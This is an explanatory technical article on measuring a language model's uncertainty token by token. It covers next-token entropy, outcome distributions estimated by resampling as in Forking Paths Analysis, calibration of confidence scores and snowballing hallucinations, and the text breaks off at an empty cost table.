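# Tracking Uncertainty Token by Token as a Language Model Writes

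## Two kinds of uncertainty in a text written one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, a selection rule picks one, and the network runs again on the lengthened text. If the rule involves chance, a long answer contains hundreds or thousands of random choices. Many of these change only a word, while a few determine the final answer. Researchers who track uncertainty token by token try to identify those few by measuring how the probabilities of the possible final answers change as the text grows. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the resampling method that much of this work builds on. Most of the experiments have used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, or openly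 available models with 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) or fewer, so their results may not carry over to the largest current systems.

### How a model produces a text

The pieces are called tokens. A token may be a whole short word, but the usual splitting scheme, byte-pair encoding, breaks rarer strings into fragments. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026), a study of models that turn plain-language requests into network configurations, gives the example of an interface name such as "ge-0/0/10", which may span several tokens. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often 100,000 or more, and at every step it gives each of them a raw score z. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

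p(w) = exp(z_w / T) / Σ_v exp(z_v / T)

The result is the next-token distribution. T is the temperature, a setting fixed by the user or the provider. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The same scores give 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2, and about 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, remark that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. Any measured uncertainty is therefore specific to the temperature used.

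Picking a token from the distribution is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, sometimes after discarding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) use both greedy decoding and sampling in *Forking Fast*. They produce one text greedily, which they call the base path, and then sample new continuations from points along it at temperature 1.0.

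Each step conditions on everything before it, including the user's prompt, and this is what "autoregressive" means. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

p(x_1, x_2, …, x_n) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1, …, x_n−1)

Small uncertainties compound quickly when token probabilities are multiplied. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of 0.99, the complete text would have a probability of only 0.37, and sampling would produce a different text almost two times in three. Herbold and Lemmerich draw the process as a tree. The root is the empty text, every node is a partial text, and every branch carries the probability of one more token. Generation only moves away from the root. A model can write "But wait" and fix its arithmetic, as it does in a solution that *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reproduces, but the correction is more text further along the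 same path.

The tree matters most when a model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. For example, a model asked to name the current British head of state might first write that the current year is 2024, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that statement. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a survey of ways to measure uncertainty in language models, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that different plausible traces can lead to different answers or reach the same answer by inconsistent routes. So the uncertainty of the answer can't be measured from variation in the trace alone.

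### Uncertainty about the next token

The usual measure of how spread out the next-token distribution is comes from information theory. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) traces it to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. For position t in the text, the next-token entropy is

H_t = −Σ_w p_t(w) ln p_t(w)

where p_t(w) is the probability of token w at that position and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. A 50/50 choice between two tokens has 0.693 nats, and a 90/10 choice has 0.325. If 100,000 tokens were all equally likely the figure would be 11.5, though real models seldom come near that. The entropy belongs to the position, before any token has filled it, so the same word can appear in one place at high entropy and in another at almost none.

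In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this quantity over more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model wrote them while solving competition mathematics problems at temperature 1. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which is near certainty. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats, a little less than the entropy of a fair coin flip. The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly connectors and openers such as "thus", "since", "wait" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". Bigelow's group uses the same name for tokens whose replacement changes the outcome, which is a different property, so "high-entropy token" is the safer name for what Wang's group measured.

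The connectors have high entropy because there are several natural ways to begin the next sentence after a finished step of algebra, and a model trained on human writing spreads its probability over them. Some of these openings lead to different mathematics, while others are only different ways of saying the same thing. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on what follows each opening, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

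### Uncertainty about the final answer

The other quantity is the outcome distribution, written o_t, which gives the probability of each answer the finished text could end in, given the text just before the model fills position t. The model could continue from there in many ways. Each continuation ends in some answer, and its probability is the product of its next-token probabilities. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that end in it.

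To add up the probabilities, an analyst must decide which texts count as the same answer. "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" share few tokens, but for most purposes they are the same answer. Herbold and Lemmerich would also let an analyst count the spelling "Edinborough" as the same response. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes the same two stages for scientific statements, first multiplying the token probabilities along each continuation and then grouping the continuations by meaning. Grouping is trivial for a multiple-choice question. A story may have no final answer to group by, and Bigelow and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a list of numbers representing the text's meaning could be used instead.

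Nobody can compute o_t exactly unless the text is very short, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different continuations of 100 tokens. Researchers instead estimate it by letting the model finish the text many times and counting how often each answer appears. This approach predates the current work on reasoning. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) gave models sentence openings with two possible grammatical readings, and measured how strongly a model expected each reading by the proportion of sampled completions that fitted it. Several later papers track only one entry of the outcome distribution, the probability of the correct answer. Ko and colleagues list "potential", "correctness score" and "success probability" among the names for it.

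Greedy decoding does not always give the most probable answer. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.3, or C with probability 0.3, and that A always leads to the answer "yes" while B and C always lead to "no". Greedy decoding takes A and answers "yes", even though the outcome distribution puts 0.6 on "no".

### How the two come apart

Either quantity can be large where the other is small, as an invented example with round numbers shows. The example extends one that Bigelow and colleagues used in 2024 to introduce the subject. The model is asked who the current British head of state is. Queen Elizabeth II died in 2022 and King Charles III succeeded her, so the answer depends on the year. Suppose the model begins its trace by writing that the question is about the present, then writes either "so" or "thus", and then gives the current year as either 2024 or 2021.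 Suppose also that every continuation after "2024" names King Charles and every continuation after "2021" names Queen Elizabeth.

| Choice of token | Probabilities | Next-token entropy | Chance of "King Charles" after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" or "thus" | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 nats | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| "2024" or "2021" | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 nats | 1 and 0 |

The connector "so" has more than twice the entropy of the year, even though only the year determines the answer. A search for the most uncertain token in this text would therefore find "so".

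The two quantities are not independent, though. Write o_t(a | w) for the chance of answer a once token w fills position t. The outcome distribution before the choice is the average over the possible choices:

o_t(a) = Σ_w p_t(w) · o_t(a | w)

In the example, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 gives the 0.9 that held before the model stated a year. It follows that a token of probability p can raise or lower the chance of any answer by at most 1 − p. If "2024" comes up, the chance of "King Charles" rises by 0.1, which is all that the formula permits. If "2021" comes up, it falls by 0.9. A token that was 99% certain to appear can hardly shift the distribution at all, because the average already included almost nothing else. (Estimates made from a small number of samples can still seem to jump at such a token, which is a matter of noise.)

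On average, choosing a token cannot remove more uncertainty about the answer than the next-token entropy at that point. Choosing the year removes the maximum, reducing the answer's entropy from 0.325 nats to zero. Choosing the connector could remove up to 0.693 nats but removes none. Low entropy is therefore fairly good evidence that a position is not a fork, meaning a token whose replacement by a probable alternative greatly changes the outcome distribution. Bigelow and colleagues examined only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, and any position where the model's top choice has such an alternative must have an entropy of about 0.2 nats or more. High entropy makes a fork possible but does not show that there is one.

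A fork can also occur without an unlucky random draw. Ko and colleagues searched math solutions by seven open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer for tokens at which the estimated chance of a correct answer fell sharply. Depending on the model, between 25% and 42% of these tokens were the model's top-ranked choice at a position where it had real alternatives. Removing the randomness from decoding would not have avoided those drops.

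The choice of measure depends on what someone wants to learn. For network configurations, *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* uses repeated sampling to check whether the outputs agree. It uses token entropy to look for the uncertain part of a configuration, since counting how often finished outputs agree doesn't show where the uncertainty is. This combination works when the output is itself the product, because an uncertain parameter then makes the result uncertain. In a reasoning trace, the uncertain token may be a word like "thus" rather than part of the answer, and finding where the answer changes requires the outcome distribution at successive positions.

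### What access each measurement needs

One can therefore track both the entropy of the next token and the distribution over final answers over the course of a text. Measuring the entropy takes only one generation, if the model's provider reveals the token probabilities. Providers that do so usually return them as "logprobs", the natural logarithms of the probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) names OpenAI and DeepSeek as two that have offered them. An entropy computed from logprobs is likely to be slightly too low, because the provider does not return the complete distribution.

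Estimating the outcome distribution requires repeated sampling. At the start of the answer, anyone with ordinary access can do this by asking the same question many times. At later points, the researcher must be able to give the model the first part of an answer and have it continue from exactly there. The 2024 method of Bigelow and colleagues also used token probabilities to weight each alternative token by its chance of occurring.

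A third kind of access is to the internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to each next-token distribution. In 2024 Bigelow and colleagues suggested that activations might predict forks and make the sampling unnecessary, but they did not test this. Reading activations requires access to the model itself, which in practice means using a model with open weights or working at the company that runs it. Papers label these kinds of access inconsistently. Ou and colleagues call any method that reads token probabilities "white-box", whereas Bigelow and colleagues call services that return those probabilities "black-box".

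The leading commercial models no longer offer most of this access. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the temperature and logprob settings from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra always uses reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can fail if they set a temperature or supply the opening of the model's reply, and the text of its reasoning is omitted unless the developer asks for a summary. An outsider can still estimate the outcome distribution at the first token by asking one of these models the same question a thousand times and counting the answers. Following that distribution through the reasoning requires an open model, or an older one such as GPT-3.5.

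## Why one confidence score for a finished answer can mislead

Most methods for estimating a language model's confidence produce one number for a whole response, called a static confidence score. Depending on the method, this score describes either the question, before any answer exists, or the finished text. The common scores measure different quantities, and after a long reasoning trace they can disagree completely about the same response.

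### What the common scores measure

The cheapest score is the probability of the answer's own tokens. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer, and the analyst looks up the probability that the model gave to the answer at that point. If the answer has several tokens, their probabilities multiply, so long answers score lower than short ones unless the analyst averages over the tokens. Either way, the score takes the reasoning for granted. It measures how predictable the answer is to someone who has just read everything leading up to it. (Self-Certainty and DeepConf are related scores that use the next-token probabilities of the whole trace.)

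Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and let it reason afresh each time. Self-consistency takes the most common answer and uses the share of samples that agree with it as the confidence score. This share estimates that answer's probability in the outcome distribution at the first token. For free-text answers, semantic entropy uses a second model to group the sampled answers by meaning, then computes the entropy over the groups. If three groups hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the samples, the simplest version of the score is 0.90 nats.

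*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence in a particular answer from overall uncertainty about a question. Semantic entropy measures the overall uncertainty, so in the example it is 0.90 nats whichever answer the user received. The share of samples that agree with the user's answer depends on which answer that was, and could be 0.6 or 0.1.

The third kind of score is the confidence that a model states in words, such as "90%". It needs no access to token probabilities. What the number ought to mean depends on when the model gives it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two possibilities as

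p_question = P(correct | question)

p_answer = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. The ideal forecast is 0.6 before each attempt, but afterward it is 1 for the six correct answers and 0 for the other four. A single number therefore can't express both the model's chance of solving the problem and whether a particular answer is correct.

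### The actress born on June 19, 1972

Bigelow and colleagues found a clear example in 2024 when they tested GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts in sequence. Question 8076 depends on which American actress was born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer is Robin Tunney.

For the first part of the response, the outcome distribution was stable and Robin Tunney was the leading answer. At token 34, where the first reasoning step names the actress, the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara". Nearly every continuation from that token on ended in Mia Sara. Sara was actually born on June 19, 1967. The next reasoning step added a second falsehood by placing her in a film she did not appear in, but the answer had already settled by then.

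When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin" at token 34, the continuations ended in a completely different mix of answers. Greedy decoding produced the original response, so "Mia" was the most probable next token, even though Robin Tunney had been the most probable final answer until then.

Bigelow and colleagues then computed three static scores for the same question. They drew 300 complete responses from the start. They also added "Therefore, the answer is:" to the end of the original response and read the next-token probabilities. Finally, they asked the model for its percentage confidence in that answer.

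| Score | Text already in place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 300 complete samples | The question | Robin Tunney leads with about 40% |
| Probability of the answer token | The question and the whole response | Mia Sara, nearly 100% |
| Confidence stated in words | The question, the response and the answer | Mia Sara, nearly 100% |

The probability of nearly 100% is an accurate forecast of what the text will say, because once a sentence has named Mia Sara as the actress, the model is almost certain to give her as the answer. But the figure isn't the chance that the answer is right, and it doesn't show that the model favoured this answer all along.

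The same thing happened with a word problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Most of the 300 samples gave the correct answer, 21, but the two late scores were close to 100% for a wrong answer, 3,528. Many responses are less dramatic than these examples. Where the statistical analysis found no abrupt change, GPT-3.5 had mostly been confident in one answer throughout, so early and late scores would have agreed.

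### Why the late score is nearly always high

The probability of an answer before any reasoning is an average over all the reasoning traces that the model might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ_r P(r | question) · P(answer | question, r)

Here r is a complete trace. The probability of the answer token is the last factor, computed for the one trace the model wrote. A trace normally reaches a conclusion, so this factor is close to 1 for the answer the trace supports and close to 0 for the others. Most of the uncertainty is in P(r | question), the probability of writing that trace rather than another, and the late score omits it.

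A model often reaches its conclusion long before its reasoning trace ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked how confident gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was in its eventual answer as it solved mathematics problems. At most steps, that confidence was close to either its level with no reasoning at all or its final level. Across the models tested, the shift between these levels usually happened in a single sentence, which on average came nearer to the middle of the trace than to the end. A score taken after the last token therefore measures confidence well after the uncertain part of the trace.

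### Errors that lead to further errors

The second falsehood in the Mia Sara response fits a pattern that Zhang, Press and colleagues named in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before doing any work. That answer was often wrong, and the model then wrote a false explanation to support it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.

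In a new conversation without its earlier answer, GPT-4 said that 13 was not a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Since all of these claims were false, a general tendency to say "no" would also have raised the figures. Even so, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain all the errors. The models had kept their claims consistent with what they had already written.

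Asking the models to reason first eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced them to 10% or less on the primes and 30% or less on the flights. But when GPT-4 did get a question wrong, it still made snowballing errors about 95% of the time. Reasoning first moves the commitment from the opening "Yes" or "No" to some step within the reasoning, where it is harder to find.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how much more likely a claim is to be false after a false claim than after a true one, using long factual answers from the Qwen3 family of open models. The ratio was 1.08 in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 in the model with 8 billion. Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in bigger models, but the ratio rose largely because the error rate after a true claim fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying those rates by the ratios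 shows that the error rate after a false claim also fell, from about 80% to about 50%. The larger model was therefore more reliable in both situations, although its error rate was proportionally higher after a false claim.

The same experiments showed a weakness in using semantic entropy to score individual claims. When several false claims came in a row, the later ones had a semantic entropy 28–34% lower than the first, so a detector that looks for high entropy would be more likely to miss them. These later claims also outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one.

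### What complete resampling leaves out

Complete samples avoid the problem of a fixed trace because each one starts again from the question. With enough samples, the share that reaches each answer gives the total uncertainty about the final answer. The 300 samples therefore showed the doubt about the actress, which neither late score reflected.

But the shares don't reveal where the model resolves that uncertainty. Write H(o_t) for the entropy of the outcome distribution just before the model fills position t. The answer is certain once the text is complete, so the entropy at the start must equal the sum of the average reductions at each position:

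H(o_1) = Σ_t E[H(o_t) − H(o_t+1)]

Complete resampling estimates only the left side. In the earlier example of the British head of state, a thousand samples would show about 90% for King Charles and 10% for Queen Elizabeth, but not that the answer depends on the year. The shares would be the same if the model instead moved gradually toward one answer or the other over fifty tokens.

Reading the thousand texts can show where they start to lead to different answers if the cause is obvious, such as a wrong year. But independent samples usually differ in wording from the first sentence or two, and it isn't clear which differences mattered. The share also depends only on the question and the final answer, so two responses that both end in Mia Sara receive the same score, even if one made its error in the first sentence and the other in the last.

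### How well the scores match accuracy in reasoning models

A score is calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the answers into bins B_m by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the n answers:

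ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

A score with a low ECE can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its right and wrong answers all get the same score. Researchers therefore also test how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer token is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared direct answers with step-by-step answers from seven models, including GPT-4o, on more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. With reasoning, the average probability of the chosen letter rose in every model, and it rose more when the letter was wrong, perhaps partly because right answers started closer to 100% and had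 less room to rise. The expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.11 to 0.28. For GPT-4o it fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11, because accuracy also improved. But on questions where a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning, ECE rose in all seven models. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also reports that confidence in the final answer tokens was only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

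Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, directly tested why reasoning makes a model's probabilities worse at ranking its answers, using models that answer questions about images. They took 3,900 reasoning traces that already contained the final answer, masked each mention of it, and recomputed the answer's probability. On their measure of ranking, 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Most of the drop therefore came from the answer appearing in the text just before the model repeated it.

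Agreement among samples held up much better. On visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised its ranking score from 0.345 to 0.684 for the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B. But on a task of naming pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the score fell from 0.525 to 0.264.

The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of trivia questions, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the non-reasoning version, with almost the same accuracy.

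Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, report less favourable results for o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They also varied how much two of the models reasoned. On questions that a model answered wrongly at every setting, more reasoning raised the ECE by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, the ECE equals the average stated confidence. Where extra reasoning improved accuracy, calibration usually improved too.

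Another kind of test used statements that experts had already rated by how confident they were in them. According to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash was overconfident on climate statements by 6 percentage points with no reasoning and by 21.3 points with a budget of 384 reasoning tokens.

These results are compatible because Yoon's group compared models trained to reason with models that were not, while the less favourable studies mostly gave one model more time. A reasoning model can state its confidence better than an ordinary model and still become too sure of a wrong answer as it continues. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and the differences between o3-mini and Claude suggest the size of the effect won't carry over from one model to the next.

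Training can also help. Finlay and colleagues trained models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. They compared the first with the share of attempts that succeeded and the second with whether that answer was correct. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics problems by 52.5% relative to the best method that trained a single confidence score.

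### When one score is enough

For many applications, it is enough to know whether to trust an answer. A company might show the confident answers and send the rest to a person, without needing to know which token caused the doubt. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods of estimating uncertainty on trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks. Two methods based on agreement among samples did best overall, though the ranking varied with the task and with whether the model reasoned first. Such methods need only the text of the answers, so they work on commercial models that return nothing else.

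Drawing ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as drawing one, and the resulting estimate is rough. If the true share is 40%, the standard error with ten samples is about 15 percentage points. Fadeeva and colleagues found that 30–50% of the samples for short trivia answers were duplicates. They got steadier scores from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step, but they tested it only on answers of at most 20 tokens, not on long reasoning traces. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes variants of self-consistency that stop sampling when the early samples agree.

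Tracking how the likely answer changes over a response multiplies the amount of sampling by the number of positions examined. That much extra computation is hard to justify if the goal is only to decide whether to show an answer. It makes more sense for someone who wants to correct the step that went wrong, or to learn whether a confident answer depended on one unlucky token.

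## Measuring the outcome distribution at every token by resampling

Forking Paths Analysis, which Bigelow and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the outcome distribution at every position of one response. The model first writes the response normally. A researcher then goes back to each token, substitutes the probable alternatives, and has the model finish the text many times from each one. Counting the final answers shows how the chance of each answer changed as the text grew, and which answers would probably have followed a different token.

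### The procedure

1. The model answers the question once. This response is the base path, and at every position the researcher records the probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. At each position t, the researcher lists the tokens with a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten. The list normally includes the token that the model actually wrote.
3. For each listed token w, the researcher gives the model the original prompt, the base path up to position t, and then w. The model samples 30 continuations from there to the end.
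4. A second model reads each finished text and extracts the final answer.
5. The researcher combines the answers into a distribution for each branch (each listed token) and one for each position.

The 2024 experiments studied gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5. On the reasoning tasks, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step." Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash extracted the answers because it was much cheaper. The maximum of ten seldom matters, since it only applies when more than ten tokens each have a probability of 5% or more.

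To do arithmetic with answers, the method turns each one into a list of numbers, R. On a question with four options, the answer B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The average of many such lists gives the share of texts that ended in each option. Bigelow and colleagues define the two distributions as

o_t,w = Σ_s p(continuation s | text before t, w) · R(s)

o_t = Σ_w p(w | text before t) · o_t,w

Here o_t,w gives the chance of each answer once token w is in place, and o_t is the average over possible tokens explained earlier.

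### One step in numbers

Take the question about the British head of state again, with less tidy figures. At some position the model writes "2024" with probability 0.7 or "2021" with probability 0.3. Of the 30 continuations after "2024", 27 name King Charles. Of the 30 after "2021", only 2 do. The estimated chance of "Charles" before the model states a year is therefore

o_t(Charles) = 0.7 × 27/30 + 0.3 × 2/30 = 0.63 + 0.02 = 0.65

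If the base path continues with "2024", the chance becomes 0.90, the same as for the "2024" branch, because the text before position t + 1 is the same in both cases. In general, when w is the token actually written at position t, o_t,w equals o_t+1.

The researcher thus measures the same quantity twice, once from the 30 continuations after "2024" and once from the fresh continuations at the next position. The two estimates will differ a little by chance. The researcher could use fewer samples by generating new continuations only for the tokens the model did not write, and reusing the next position's continuations for the token it did write. But neighbouring estimates would then share many samples, so a chance error at one position would spread to the positions before it. Statistical tests that assume independent errors would then be invalid.

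The example also shows why it helps to keep the branches separate. The chance of "Charles" rises by only 0.25 along the base path, from 0.65 to 0.90, but differs by 0.83 between the branches. The rise equals the difference between the branches multiplied by 0.3, the probability of "2021", the token not taken. If that probability were 0.05, the rise would be about 0.04 and hard to see on a graph of o_t, even though one response in twenty would take the "2021" branch, where "Charles" is much less likely. Bigelow and colleagues therefore analysed the two distributions separately, with a change point model for o_t and a survival analysis for o_t,w.

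### Whether to weight the continuations

The formula for o_t,w weights each continuation by its probability. This is correct if s runs over every possible continuation once. In the experiment, s runs over 30 sampled continuations. Sampling already produces the probable ones more often, so weighting them by probability counts it twice.

The probabilities of 30 long texts add up to almost nothing, so the analyst must also divide by their sum to get shares that add up to 1. As the number of samples grows, the weighted share of answer a then approaches

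Σ_(x ending in a) p(x)² / Σ_(all x) p(x)²

when it should approach the sum of p(x) over the continuations that end in a. Suppose one continuation with probability 0.4 names Charles, and six differently worded continuations with probability 0.1 each name Elizabeth. The true chance of "Charles" is 0.4. The weighted estimate tends toward 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.06), or 0.73. An answer that the model reaches through one stock phrase gains at the expense of an answer that it can word in many ways.

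The bias also favors short continuations, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. It disappears only if a continuation's probability is unrelated to its answer, which is unlikely when one answer takes longer to work out than another.

The weights also add noise. If two continuations of 100 tokens differ by 0.05 nats per token in their average log-probability, one receives 148 times the weight of the other. A few continuations can then determine the estimate, while most of the 30 samples barely affect it.

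A plain average within each branch has neither problem:

o_t,w ≈ (1/S) · Σ_s R(s)

where S is the number of continuations. Each sampled continuation ends in answer a with exactly the probability being estimated, so the expected share is correct for any S. Weights would be needed if the continuations came from some other distribution q, in which case each would get the weight p/q. Here q and p are the same, and the weight is 1. Weighting by probability is also right for a list that contains each distinct text once, such as the output of beam search.

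The branch weights, 0.7 and 0.3, have to come from the next-token distribution. The researcher draws 30 continuations for every listed token, however likely the token is, so the samples contain no information about how often the model would take each branch. The weights must also be computed at the temperature used to sample the continuations. At temperature 0.6, for example, they would become about 0.80 and 0.20.

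*Forking Fast*, the 2026 follow-up by Bigelow and colleagues, still describes the outcome distribution as weighted by the probability of the continuation. But its analysis of sampling noise fits the plain average, because it treats the answers in each branch as counts from independent draws and the branch probabilities as known exactly.

It is hard to say how much the weighting affected the 2024 results. For the question about the actress and the word problem from GSM8K, the plain counts from the 300 complete responses matched the outcome distribution that Forking Paths Analysis gave at the first token. So the weighting seems to have done little harm on those two questions, at least at the start of the text.

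### Extracting the answers

In 2024 the second model received each response with a request to state the final answer briefly. Short Python functions then cleaned up its reply. For mathematics, the function removed commas and kept the first number, so that "1" and "1.0" counted as the same answer. For multiple choice, it accepted only a bare letter. Replies that the functions could not parse went into a category called "Other", as did any answer outside the six most probable.

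Errors in extracting answers can look like changes in the model's uncertainty. Some HotpotQA questions have answers that a model can phrase in several ways, and the extraction sometimes counted the phrasings as different outcomes. Bigelow and colleagues noticed that these variants could still show stable patterns and sharp changes over the course of a text. A sharp change of this kind means that an earlier token affected how the model worded its answer, not which answer it gave.

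The "Other" category needs checking because it combines rare answers with texts that have no answer. The 2026 experiments limited continuations to 400 tokens for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1,536 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. In one DeepSeek example, the fork was the point where continuations stopped reaching an answer. A researcher who saw only a drop in the share of correct answers might conclude that the model had made a mistake, when it had actually become stuck or reached the token limit.

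For stories and other texts without a final answer, R could be an embedding, a list of numbers representing meaning, as Bigelow and colleagues suggested. The formulas would still work, but averaging the embeddings can hide a split. If half the continuations are holiday stories and half are science fiction, the average lies between the two and may resemble neither. The average could also move because the style changed, even if the plot didn't. Grouping the embeddings into clusters and counting the continuations in each can avoid the first problem, though the result then depends on the choice of clusters.

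The 2024 experiments did not use embeddings. For their story task, Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opening sentence and required a five-sentence story that ended with one of two supplied sentences. Having only two possible endings made the outcomes easy to count, but the stories were more constrained than the writing most people ask for.

### Choosing the base path

A greedy base path is the usual choice because it is reproducible in principle and makes results from different questions easier to compare. However, most services sample their responses, so users may rarely see the greedy one. The forks along the greedy path may also differ from those in a typical response.

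A sampled base path is more representative than a greedy one, and it allows a check on the measurement. Because o_t is the average of the distributions that could follow it, the chance of any answer should stay constant on average over many sampled paths. A consistent trend would point to a fault, such as using the wrong temperature for the continuations. Greedy paths do not allow this check, because always taking the most probable token can steadily raise or lower the chance of an answer.

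Choosing a path because of how it ended also removes the check. *Token level forking paths in reasoning traces*, an informal blog post with three hand-picked examples, examines traces in which an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly. The success rate on such a path must end near 100% wherever it began, so a rise is expected. The traces can still show where the rate rises and whether it rises gradually or suddenly.

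### Tokens, sentences and the 5% cutoff

Examining every token gives the most exact location for a fork. Examining only the start of each sentence is far cheaper, but a change then belongs to a whole sentence and the responsible word remains unknown. In 2026 Bigelow and colleagues used token steps for Llama and sentence steps for DeepSeek, whose responses are much longer. They also tested measurements at regular intervals of several tokens. With 30 continuations per branch, the average error near forks in the Llama responses was 0.067 at intervals of 4 tokens and 0.159 at intervals of 16. (The error here is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and reference probabilities.)

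A search can also take two passes. The Qwen3 blog post first sampled at intervals of 100 tokens, then examined every token in the traces that looked interesting. This avoids most of the sampling when a trace contains one lasting change, but it will miss a place where the answer changes and changes back within the same 100 tokens.

The 5% cutoff limits the number of branches and focuses resampling on tokens the model is reasonably likely to write. Any word could change the outcome if a researcher forced it into the text. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a story in which Billy wakes up in a "coconut". They excluded such cases because the model would almost never produce them.

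After the cutoff, the remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the analyst divides each by their total. If the listed tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 0.9. Rescaling can change the estimated chance of an answer by at most 0.1, the total probability of the tokens left out, and usually changes it by much less. But where dozens of next tokens are about equally likely, the cutoff may leave out most of the probability.

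The chance of sampling a rare token also grows with the length of the text. If the excluded tokens have a total probability of 1% at each of 150 positions, a sampled response has a 78% chance of containing at least one of them. The cutoff applies only to the position under examination, and the continuations may include any token the sampling settings allow. So o_t includes the effects of rare tokens later in the text, but the analysis cannot identify any of those tokens as a fork.

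### What one path costs

The number of continuations is the length of the base path multiplied by the average number of branches per position and by S. For a path of 150 tokens with S = 30, that is 4,500 times the average number of branches per position. If the alternative responses are as long as the original, a continuation averages about 75 tokens, since the length falls from about 150 tokens at the first position to almost zero at the last. OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct* page lists prices of $2 per million output tokens and $1.50 per million input tokens. The output alone therefore costs about $0.68 multiplied by the average number of branches per position.

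| Average branches per position | Continuations | Tokens written | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|
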